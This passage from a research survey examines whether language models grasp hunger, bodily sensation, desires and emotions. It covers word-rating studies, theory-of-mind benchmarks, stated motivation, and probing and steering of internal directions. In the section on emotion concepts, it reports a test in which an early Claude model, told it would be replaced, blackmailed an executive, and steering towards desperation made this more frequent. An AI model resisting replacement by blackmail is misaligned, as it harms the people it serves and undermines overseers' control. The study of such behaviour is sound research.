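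This evidence is weak for the inner body. Gemini's gap there was larger than PaLM 2's, even though Gemini was trained on images. The measure of how closely a scale relates to sight also ignores whether the relationship is positive or negative, so the inner body could count as related to sight because people cannot see what they feel inside. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images do not seem necessary for that level of agreement.

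A gap between a text-only model and people also doesn't show that the missing knowledge came from people's senses. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains, and whether researchers can separate the two at all.

### Wording, context and scale

How researchers phrase the question probably affects the result. Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, gave models the original Lancaster instructions, which are worded in terms of what "you" experience, and concluded that the models struggle to estimate people's ratings. A model that developers have trained to deny having a body could score "hungry" at 0 and still be able to predict accurately how people would score it.

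Single words are also ambiguous. Someone can be hungry for lunch or hungry for power, and only the first involves much bodily feeling. Trott and Bergen therefore asked people to rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, so that "table" appeared as both a piece of furniture and a grid of data. They found that ratings of a word on its own mostly reflect its most common meaning, which is usually the more concrete one. GPT-4's ratings of the words in context matched people's reasonably well. Rating words in context is closer to what an agent has to do, since it never receives "hungry" on its own and must distinguish a user who is "hungry for feedback" from one who wants food.

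Somewhat newer models still give uneven results. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models rated 695 words that children learn early on 21 features, including all the Lancaster scales. Every model's ratings correlated with people's above 0.82 for how concrete a word is and for how easily a body can interact with what the word names, but below 0.45 for how exciting the word is.

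Xu and colleagues found that the models agreed with people about excitement, one of the Glasgow qualities, more closely than people agree with one another. The two studies used different words and different human ratings, so their results need not conflict. But they show that models can also agree poorly with people on scales that don't involve the senses, and that a low correlation on a bodily scale need not come from the lack of a body.

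Hagihara and Miyazawa also found that GPT-4o-mini ranked words much as people did for how easily the body can interact with the things they name, but its scores had a very different spread. A rank correlation does not detect this difference. If a model made the same mistake about hunger, it would rank "starving" above "peckish" but could badly misjudge the gap between them. That would matter to an agent deciding whether a user can wait to eat.

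### Remembered ratings and trained ratings

The Lancaster norms are public, so a model may have seen them in training. If it repeated them, its score would reflect only memorization. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, looked for signs of memorization in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. They asked each model to rate 390 words from the Glasgow Norms and two other sets ten times, shuffling the lists each time.

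The published averages have several decimal places, but the models nearly always answered in whole or half numbers, even though the prompts allowed decimals. When Kello and colleagues averaged the ten answers, about half of the newer models' correlations with human ratings were still above 0.9. Agreement was weaker on scales where the human raters disagreed more, such as how funny a word is. A model reproducing stored averages would have no obvious reason to do worse on those scales. Kello and colleagues conclude that the models work out their ratings from how people use words.

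These results make word-for-word recall unlikely. But a model could still have learned the published numbers approximately, and the experiment did not include the Lancaster scales. Ratings people gave after a model's training ended would be a cleaner test.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model on the ratings through fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case words paired with their human scores. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) examines this approach, which Hollander had also recommended. Kello and colleagues cite a model fine-tuned on other kinds of ratings, whose scores for words outside its training set correlated with people's at up to 0.95.

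Fine-tuning might draw out knowledge that a model already had, or it might supply that knowledge. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on the scores for "hungry" and "thirsty" and then test it on "peckish", which the fine-tuning examples don't mention. A correct score would mean that the model had already learned from its original training text that "peckish" is similar to "hungry", and that fine-tuning taught it how raters use the scale. Improvement on the words used in fine-tuning would show much less, because the model could have memorised their scores.

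A stricter test would fine-tune a model on ratings for some senses, such as taste and smell, and leave out the inner-body scale entirely. If the model's inner-body ratings still improved, the new examples are very unlikely to have supplied all of that knowledge directly. They might have supplied some of it, since words that score high for taste may also tend to score high or low for inner sensation.

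A program cannot have memorized ratings for invented words, because no published table contains them. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a program to predict Lancaster ratings from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect how people use words. They then asked 281 people which of several made-up words best evoked a particular sense or movement. The participants' choices matched the program's scores to a statistically significant degree on 6 of the 11 scales. The program must therefore have learned something general about how words sound or look on the page when it was trained on human ratings of real words.

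### Where people feel beauty

A model may know that people feel hunger in the stomach because people often write about it, but they write much less about where in the body they feel a response to a landscape. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, tested this kind of knowledge with 347 photographs.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 511 people each saw 18 of the pictures. They rated how beautiful, pleasant and exciting each picture was, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt something. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions. These were leading models in June 2025 and accept images.

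The models did well at judging beauty. They rated the pictures about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people did on a nine-point scale, but their ratings were closer to any one person's ratings than another person's ratings typically were. They linked beauty to joy and satisfaction, and ugliness to disgust, much as people did.

The models' answers about bodily sensation were very different from people's. People felt more in the upper abdomen when they found a picture more beautiful, but beauty had no reliable link with sensation anywhere else in the body. Most of the models' answers did not show the link with the upper abdomen. Instead, the models associated more beautiful pictures with less sensation in the hands and feet. For excitement, people reported more sensation only in the lower abdomen, whereas the models often reported more all over the body.

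Abe and colleagues argue that inner sensations are hard to learn about from text because nobody else can observe them and people differ in how well they notice and describe them. Their result also resembles the one found when blind people sorted animals by colour. The link between beauty and the upper abdomen is hard to infer from other facts, and few people are likely to have written it down. Hunger is different because people constantly mention what causes it, where they feel it and what ends it.

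The methods may explain some of the difference. People clicked wherever they felt something, while the models had to give a number for each of seven body parts, which could lead them to report sensations everywhere. Abe and colleagues add that training may also have contributed. One of Anthropic's published principles for training Claude favours responses that do not imply having a body. A model trained this way might give poor answers about its own sensations even if it had learned what people feel.

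People's craving had no significant link with how beautiful they found a picture, whereas Claude and Gemini associated craving with beauty and GPT-4o associated it with ugliness. Abe and colleagues suggest that people separate bodily desire from the appreciation of beauty and that models may not.

That explanation fits Claude and Gemini better than GPT-4o, whose answers showed the opposite pattern. The comparison was also uneven, because the models scored every emotion on a scale while people picked only their top three. Someone who felt a mild craving at a picture of a cake, but felt joy, calm and nostalgia more strongly, would have recorded no craving. The disagreement among the models is more informative, since they cannot all be right about how craving relates to beauty in people.

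### Bodily detail that nobody asks for

A rating question tells the model which sense to consider, but someone who writes that they have not eaten since yesterday gives no such instruction, so the model has to connect the sentence to hunger unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments on abstract words with 21 models, including leading ones. The task was to list the properties that each word suggests, without rating scales. The models' lists differed considerably and consistently from people's in how they connected the words to experience. Related studies that the paper cites found that models can approximate people's ratings of how strongly words involve the senses and emotions. Models may therefore be able to recover more about the bodily side of words than they produce unprompted, but comparing separate studies gives only weak support for this.

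Stories are another place where a writer has to decide how much bodily detail to include. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, took 1,000 story prompts from the website Reddit, each with a story written by a person, and collected a story for each prompt from 19 models. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers then used the Lancaster norms to score all 20,000 stories on each scale:

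score = (1/*N*) Σ *r*(*w*) × *v*(*w*).

Here *r*(*w*) is the human rating of the word *w* on that scale, *v*(*w*) is a weight between 0 and 1 that is higher for rarer words, and *N* is the number of rated words in the story. The weight keeps very common words from outweighing the rest.

Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten of twelve scales, the last of which measured how concrete the language was. The differences were small, however. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while most of the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. In response to a prompt about meeting God in disguise, Gemini 2.0 Flash began with a chipped mug warming the narrator's hands and rain on the window, while Phi 4 began with a narrator who had always noticed odd things about everyday life. If the lack of a body determined how a model writes about sensation,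 both models should have differed from people in the same direction.

Models can also represent sensory language without using much of it. Hicke and colleagues fed 272,600 human stories through five smaller models, including GPT-2, and trained probes to predict each story's sensory scores from the models' internal activity. The probes succeeded for at least several of the sensory scales. Failure to learn about sensory language is therefore a less likely explanation for why models use little of it.

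The researchers suspect that models learn to use less sensory language in the later stages of training, when people compare two answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. In a set of such comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, they found that the rejected answers contained more language of sight, touch and movement than the preferred ones. Rejected answers also tended to be richest on the scales where models used less sensory language than people, though this correlation doesn't prove that the training was responsible.

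The exception was inner-body language, which was slightly more common in the preferred answers. This may be because the scoring method can count emotional language as inner-body language. One example Hicke and colleagues give of strong inner-body language is a sentence about the capacity to love others, which doesn't mention hunger, thirst or pain. People may therefore have preferred answers that talked about feelings. If so, training on their preferences could make a model more likely to sympathise with a user who has missed lunch, without making it better at judging how hungry that user is.

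## Behavioural tests of reasoning about wants

Word ratings test what a model has learned about hunger in general. An agent also has to work out what a particular person wants, which may be something unusual. Psychologists have tested this ability in children for decades, and researchers now give language models written versions of the same tests.

### Giving someone the food they like

In *Early reasoning about desires* (1997), Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had an experimenter taste crackers and raw broccoli in front of toddlers. With some children, she acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, although nearly all the children preferred crackers themselves. Then she held out her hand and asked for some food. Most 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, while most 14-month-olds gave her crackers.

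Henry Wellman and David Liu used a spoken version in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), where "theory of mind" means the ability to work out what other people want, believe and feel. A preschool child says whether they would rather have a carrot or a cookie, hears that a toy man prefers the other snack, and predicts which one he will choose. This was the easiest task in the sequence, and children typically pass it before they can predict what someone with a false belief will do.

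In both tasks, the other person's preference differs from the child's. If they matched, a child who assumed that everyone likes crackers would still answer correctly. The mismatch shows whether the child can attribute to someone else a want that the child doesn't share.

A language model could make the younger toddlers' mistake even though it has no taste for crackers itself, because it has learned that most people prefer crackers to raw broccoli and may rely on that. An agent might similarly keep offering lunch to a user who is fasting, because most people who haven't eaten want food. The hard cases for a model are those in which one person's want differs from what people usually want.

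### Desire questions in benchmarks

*ToMBench* (2024), a multiple-choice test of theory of mind, has four kinds of questions about desire. They cover people who want different things, one person with several desires, the effects of desires on actions and emotions, and actions that contradict a stated desire.

*UniToMBench* (2025) uses the same four categories. When prompted directly, GPT-4o answered 95 per cent of the questions about differing desires correctly. Its score fell to 55 per cent with SimToM, a prompting method that first has the model take the character's perspective. GPT-4o mini scored 50 per cent both ways. Every score in this category is a multiple of five per cent, so the category may contain as few as 20 questions. Even then, the fall would be from 19 correct answers to 11, which is large, and odd for a method meant to help.

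*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests and one of the newest. It has 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 tasks, including a written version of Repacholi and Gopnik's food task. The 22 models tested, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, averaged about 95 per cent on questions about a person with several desires, but only about 60 per cent on the food task. Two human annotators agreed on the answer to every question in both tasks.

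The lowest scores on the food task suggest a systematic error. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, but Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5 per cent. It must have reliably chosen a wrong option, perhaps the food the other character liked. The same model scored 71 per cent on questions about hidden emotions, which children usually master years after the food task.

The 60 per cent average is weak evidence of how well the best current models perform, because many of the 22 models were small or old. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the benchmark's questions and proposed answers to them, and the annotators agreed with all of its answers on the food task. On a task about persuading someone who wants something different, the annotators always agreed with each other but rejected GPT-5.1's answer to 17 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.1 could apparently keep track of who likes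 which food, but was less reliable at choosing an argument that would appeal to someone with a particular want.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another benchmark that covers desire. Models played characters in a conversation and wrote down each character's thoughts before each line, and other models then had to infer those thoughts. Strong models did worse than people, but mainly on false beliefs.

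### Motives in everyday scenes

In the food task, the model is told what the person likes, but users often don't state their motives. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer motives from a description of a person and a situation. Its 600 questions are based on 200 scenes drawn from invented profiles, Amazon reviews and blogs. Some ask why a person did something, some ask what a person with a given motive will do, and the hardest ask for both.

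One of the hardest questions concerns Samantha, a country singer with deep roots in her community. She is working with barbecue cooks across Texas, visiting their restaurants, joining in the cooking and listening to local stories. The question notes that she values authenticity and a connection with her audience, and asks what she is most likely to do next and why. The options are:

- make a promotional video about barbecue to improve her public image
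- write a barbecue cookbook out of a passion for cooking
- compose an emotional ballad about her experiences to deepen her connection with the community
- organise a fundraising concert out of commitment to local causes
- appear on a cooking show with a famous chef in pursuit of fame
- plan a barbecue festival to encourage community engagement

The human answer is the ballad, because Samantha is a musician and a song would let her share what she has just experienced with her audience. GPT-4o chose the concert, reasoning that someone with strong community ties would want to support local causes. Yong and colleagues call this answer overly idealistic, because nothing in the scene suggests that anyone needs money.

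The ballad fits the scene better, but the concert is not absurd. The correct answer here is whatever most people choose, whereas in the food task it follows from the text. A model can therefore lose marks for an unusual but defensible interpretation of Samantha. Fifteen annotators helped check the questions. Five answered each one, and their answers matched the intended ones 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 80.9 per cent, the highest of the 29 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

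Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors often came from assuming that people are more logical or more principled than they are. The model also relied on general assumptions instead of details in the scene, and favoured actions that seemed easy without considering whether they would work. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score to 76.3 per cent. Yong and colleagues suggest that people find the expected answer by intuition, while a model that reasons at length can end up rejecting it. An agent that makes these errors might expect a hungry user to wait for the healthy meal they had planned.

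The benchmark also groups its questions by Abraham Maslow's five levels of need, the most basic of which includes food and rest.

| Level of need | GPT-4o | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| Safety | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| Love and belonging | 77.3% | 68.3% |
| Esteem | 80.0% | 70.1% |
| Self-actualisation | 82.8% | 76.5% |

All ten models did better on physiological needs than on love and belonging. If the lack of a body were the main obstacle to understanding wants, they should have done worst on those physiological needs. Yong and colleagues suggest that people often leave the motives behind love and belonging implicit when they write. A person may mention hunger when writing about buying a sandwich but leave out loneliness when writing about phoning an old friend. The questions at each level may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. Choosing the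 right motive from a list doesn't require knowing how strong it is, and experience of hunger may help most with judging that strength.

### Recognising a feeling and claiming to share it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested 11 models on both between June and November 2024. In one test of cognitive empathy, respondents read about a situation and choose the emotion it would cause. GPT-4o got 80 per cent right, compared with 71 per cent for psychology students in Sydney. The best models also got perfect scores on stories about lies and misunderstandings, though they were compared with children on that test.

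Williams and Rosman tested affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they have certain reactions to other people's feelings. They told the models to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14 and five models scored 0, while undergraduates in an earlier study averaged about 44.

These scores are lower than a respondent with no feeling at all would get. The questionnaire has 16 items worth up to 4 points each, and standard scoring reverses half of them because they describe unsympathetic reactions, such as irritation when someone cries. A respondent who answers "never" to everything should therefore get 32. Williams and Rosman describe the score as the sum of the responses. If they did not reverse half the items, a model that always answered "never" would get 0, and comparing its score with the students' would be misleading.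 Counting refusals as zero could also explain the low scores.

Even with correct scoring, it is unclear what the questionnaire measures in a system without a body. When a student reports getting upset at other people's misfortune, researchers can check the answer against the student's heart rate or willingness to help. A model has no heart rate, and developers often train models to deny having feelings. A model trained to speak warmly about itself could score much higher without understanding users any better. The questionnaire would be more informative if a model's answers predicted its other behaviour, such as how seriously it takes an injury that a user mentions in passing.

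### A purchase as a treat

Someone who has just finished a hard week may want a nicer jar of jam than usual. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether models respond to hints of this kind. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products.

A neutral prompt included only the user's need for the product. Other prompts added a cue that suggested buying for enjoyment, which economists call hedonic consumption, or for a practical purpose. For example, the user had recently earned a small reward, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason.

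Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. It gives product *j* the value

*u*ⱼ = *α*_Q *q*ⱼ − *α*_P *p*ⱼ,

where *q*ⱼ is its quality, *p*ⱼ is its price, and *α*_Q and *α*_P are the weights that the buyer gives to each. According to the theory, people compare a purchase with similar ones in the past and see it as either a treat or a practical purchase. Seeing it as a treat makes quality matter more relative to price. Suppose the premium jam is 20 points better and costs £3 more. If each point of quality is worth 10p to the buyer, the extra quality is worth £2 and the standard jar wins. If the occasion doubles that to 20p, the extra quality is worth £4 and the premium jar wins.

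Every model chose the premium product more often after hedonic cues than after practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than an ordinary purchase raised the share of premium choices by 248 per cent. Paying with a gift card rather than from a current account raised it by only 36 per cent, although Sun and colleagues note that similar changes have substantial effects on people.

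The models mostly didn't reach these choices in the way the theory describes. Sun and colleagues varied the prices and quality of the premium products to measure how much each mattered to ten of the models. They left out GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because they could not obtain the necessary probabilities from them. Hedonic cues made price matter less and quality matter more, as the theory predicts, in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. In 12 per cent, both effects were reversed. This comparison assumes the theory is right about people.

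A model could produce the overall pattern by associating treats with premium products and giving the premium option a fixed bonus. Its choices would then shift in the same direction as the user's wants, but might not reflect how much extra the user was willing to pay. Choices after the neutral prompt were also much closer to those after hedonic cues than to those after practical ones. Without other information, an agent of this kind would tend to shop as if the user wanted a treat.

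### What models say they want

In the tests described so far, except the empathy questionnaire, models answered questions about other people or made choices on a user's behalf. Two 2026 studies instead asked models about their own motivation and feelings, then checked whether the answers predicted the models' choices. Both studies treat the answers as behaviour, not as evidence of experience.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Each model gave similar ratings when asked twice. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, while repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got low ones.

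In separate sessions, the models saw two tasks and had to pick one to carry out. The further a model had rated one task above the other, the more likely it was to pick that task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Nahum and colleagues stopped each model before it began the task, so it never had to do the work it chose.

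Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence before some tasks, either promising a $1,000 reward for success or saying that the task was probably too hard and the effort would make no difference. Models promised the reward reported more motivation and picked the task more often, while discouraged models reported less motivation and picked it less often. Discouragement also led to worse work, but encouragement didn't reliably lead to better work.

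Stated motivation therefore predicted choice. The action theory of desire requires, among other things, a disposition to choose some tasks over others. But a model's ratings and choices could both draw on what people write about enjoyable and tedious work. The models responded to the offer of $1,000 although they had no way to spend it, and they reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter. In the same study, 162 people estimated how motivated a typical person or an AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the estimates for people and at 0.39 with those for AI systems. Some tasks were illegal or beyond a text-based system, so the models may have preferred others simply because they could do them.

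Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used money because it allows exact comparisons. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. Marks and Vollberg described the strength of the reported feeling about an amount *x* with the function

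*f*(*x*) = *βx*^*ρ*,

where *β* is the strength of the feeling about £1, with separate values for gains and losses. If *ρ* is 1, ten times as much money produces ten times the feeling. If *ρ* is 0.2, it produces only about 1.6 times the feeling.

When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, *ρ* was between 0.01 and 0.37, so even small sums often got strong ratings. Most models also reported stronger feelings about gains than about equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about the same. A model that had only been pretrained showed the same pattern, which suggests that it comes partly from the pretraining text, where positive words are more common than negative ones.

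These ratings depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, *ρ* rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the stronger response to gains disappeared or reversed. A model that could read a fixed feeling from its internal state should not change its ratings this much because the prompt includes other amounts. But people's ratings also shift when they can compare options, so the change doesn't show that the models' ratings were arbitrary.

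The ratings did not reliably predict the models' gambles better than the amounts of money did. Kimi K2.5's ratings were better predictors in one comparison, when the model could see its earlier ratings while choosing, but not when the researchers allowed each simulated participant its own attitude to money. The models' choices showed little of people's strong aversion to losses.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because they used different kinds of choices. A model has no simple rule for choosing between planning a holiday and summarising a report, so its ratings of those tasks help predict which it will choose. But it can decide most gambles by calculating the average payoff, so its stated feelings explain little about those choices. Neither study manipulated a bodily need, so they don't show whether a model that claims to be hungry would choose accordingly.

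### Familiar stories and unfamiliar ones

A model might do well on these tests because its training data contained similar questions, including Repacholi and Gopnik's test with crackers and broccoli. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats this as part of a wider problem of construct validity: a test that measures an ability in people may not measure it in a model. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that trivial changes to familiar stories about false beliefs could make a model fail, although a model with a good grasp of belief should still have passed.

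New questions reduce the problem, which is why Yong and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly between 90 and 100 per cent on tasks used in earlier benchmarks, but below 60 per cent on many questions from newly added tasks. Familiarity with the older tasks could explain part of this gap, but some of the new tasks require spatial reasoning, which is difficult for models anyway.

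In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, they told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Choosing the smaller amount shows that people like Tenits. In another, they told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people want more money. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, as if people had shown a liking for them.

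This is what one would expect from a system that learns which options people choose without considering why. An agent could make the same mistake by concluding that a user who always takes the free office salad over a £12 burger likes salad. But the prompt in both experiments also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which might lead a human reader to look for a preference too. The models were also older, and they were choosing for themselves, not explaining what people wanted.

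Similar changes to the food task would better test whether a model understands desire. A character could love an invented food that everyone else in the story finds revolting. Or a character could choose broccoli only because the crackers are out of reach, and that choice wouldn't show what the character likes. A model that handled many such cases could not be relying on the original story.

### What a test of hunger would need

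None of these tests varies hunger, thirst or fatigue in steps and compares a model's answers with what people do at each level. MotiveBench has questions about physiological needs, but each describes one fixed scene. A model could get all of them right by knowing that hungry people want food, without knowing how much four hours without food differs from fourteen.

A better test would describe the same person many times, changing only the time since their last meal. It would leave out the word "hungry", as users often do, and ask the model to predict specific choices. The model's predictions should be compared with answers from people who had gone without food, since people who have just eaten are poor judges of hunger. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment could supply one comparison, in which a model would have to predict how often workers picked the unhealthy snack for each combination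 of when they chose and when the snack would arrive.

The test should also cover behaviour that hunger does not change. March and colleagues found no reliable evidence of a large drop in donations when people were hungry, but a model that has learned the common belief that hunger makes people selfish might predict one. Since the published results may be in the model's training text, the researchers would need new, unreleased human data.

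Some cases should separate the need for food from the wish to eat, for example by describing a patient with no appetite or a traveller who lands between local mealtimes. For fatigue, the test could vary hours of work and length of breaks, because short breaks relieve only part of the fatigue, as Müller and colleagues describe. All the questions should be about someone other than the model, because telling a model that it is hungry would test whether the description changes its own choices, not whether it understands a hungry person.

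## Measurements inside models: represented states and reported states

All these tests judge a model by what it writes. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also record them, and alter them to see how the output changes. They have done this for emotions and pain. Their experiments show more directly than written answers whether a model represents a state, and whether its reports about itself depend on that state.

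### Finding, reading and adding a direction

A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long, which reflects the token and the text before it. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept.

Suppose researchers wanted a direction for hunger. They would collect sentences about hungry people, and comparison sentences that were as similar as possible apart from the hunger. They would run both sets through the model, record its numbers at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

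**v** = average(hunger sentences) − average(comparison sentences).

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. Van Paridon and colleagues built their direction from cold to hot in a similar way, but they used one fixed list of numbers for each word. Here the lists come from a running model, so they can differ between "hungry for lunch" and "hungry for power".

The direction **v** depends heavily on the comparison sentences. If the hunger sentences mention kitchens and the others don't, **v** will partly represent kitchens. If the comparison sentences are all cheerful, it will partly represent unpleasantness. Researchers therefore include comparison sentences about related states and often remove from **v** the patterns that vary most in unrelated text.

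To read the direction in new text, researchers multiply the model's numbers by the matching numbers in **v** and add up the results. A high total means that the pattern is strongly present. They can also train a probe to classify the text from the model's internal activity. But a probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information, so researchers also need steering, which adds some amount of the direction while the model runs:

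**h**′ = **h** + *c***v**.

Here **h** is the model's original list of numbers and *c* sets how strongly the direction is applied. If the output changes in a way that fits the concept, and a random direction of the same size doesn't have that effect, the direction can influence what the model does.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in the model's activity on emotionally neutral text.

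The directions responded to situations as well as to emotion words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the model's later layers, although the user expressed no fear. The directions were also arranged similarly to how people relate emotions to one another. The direction for fear was close to the one for anxiety, and the main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

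*World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sofroniew and colleagues had told the model not to name the emotion in its stories, so that the directions would reflect concepts and not particular words. But one of the stories about desperation is about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, and writers often use "desperate" near words like these. The paper shows that averaging a fixed list of numbers for each word is enough to tell emotions apart in text, even when texts that name an emotion are excluded. A successful probe could therefore be detecting typical vocabulary. This objection applies less to the Tylenol test, where only a number changed, and it doesn't address the steering results.

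Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and scored each activity by how often the model preferred it, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and formatting data into tables scored 1,374. The researchers then steered the model's activations at the words describing an activity. Adding the direction for "blissful" raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Nahum and colleagues had found that models' stated motivation predicts their choices, and this experiment shows that changing a model's activations can change its choices. But because the researchers steered at the words describing the activity, the model may have interpreted the activity as more pleasant rather than wanting the same activity more.

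Among the emotions they discuss in detail, desperation is the closest to wanting, since a desperate person badly wants something and is running out of ways to get it. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased blackmail, while steering it towards "calm" reduced it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rate as 72 per cent with steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0 per cent with steering in the opposite direction.

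The desperation direction also became active in an ordinary coding session, when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The model was responding to a count in its text, which is a state description, although a person might describe it as getting anxious about a shrinking supply. Its training data included many stories about people running out of time or money.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state. The directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, although the model can recover a character's mood from earlier text. The researchers also trained a probe to detect emotions that a speaker had but was not expressing. It worked on dialogues written for the purpose but found little emotional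 content in ordinary documents.

The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other participant's. Neither representation is specific to Claude, since replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced nearly the same directions. So when the direction for sadness is active during Claude's turn, it represents the speaker's emotion as it would for any sad speaker, including a fictional one.

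### Whether these patterns work as emotions do

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that a system could have emotions without a body or conscious feeling. They distinguish two functions of emotion, interpreting a situation in light of what matters to the individual and reorganising how the individual responds, and ask whether Claude's representations perform them. While a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, and they are ready to flee.

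They find partial support for the first function, since the model detects what is emotionally significant in a conversation. But each emotion has a consistent direction in Claude, whereas brain studies have found that the same human emotion produces different patterns of activity in different people and situations. They conclude that the directions are more like the learned meanings of emotion words. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers obtained each direction by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would have hidden much of the variation between one instance of fear and another.

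Their objection about the second function is more serious. They argue that the directions change the model's output just as any other information in the context would, without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or shifting motivation. The same objection would apply to a direction for hunger that only made a model write about food, since hunger draws people's attention to food as well as making them talk about it.

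However, Goldenberg and Gross infer this from how models are built and cite no measurement. Although each calculation passes through the same fixed sequence of layers, how much each earlier token influences the next one depends on the model's current activity, so steering could change what the model draws on. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers could test whether steering makes them decide sooner. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. Steering shows that the emotion directions have effects, but nobody has yet shown that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act.

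### A direction for pain

Pain is a better comparison with hunger than most emotions are, because pain and hunger both begin in the body and push an animal to act. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 openly available models from five families. They wrote 200 sentences. Half described pain, defined broadly to include physical pain, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. Each sentence in the other half shared something with pain but described fear, another negative emotion such as anger, a bad event in the world, a painless bodily sensation such as sunlight on the skin, or a neutral fact.

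The resulting direction separated pain sentences from the rest in every model. In tests on held-out natural-language sentences, a pain sentence scored higher than a comparison sentence 91 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Models that had only been pretrained did about as well as those trained further, so the direction probably comes from the pretraining text.

Tagliabue and colleagues also wrote sentences about injuries that explicitly caused no pain. These sentences scored lower on the direction than the pain sentences but higher than the other comparisons, so the direction partly reflects injury. A similar check would matter for hunger because a need for food and an urge to eat can occur separately.

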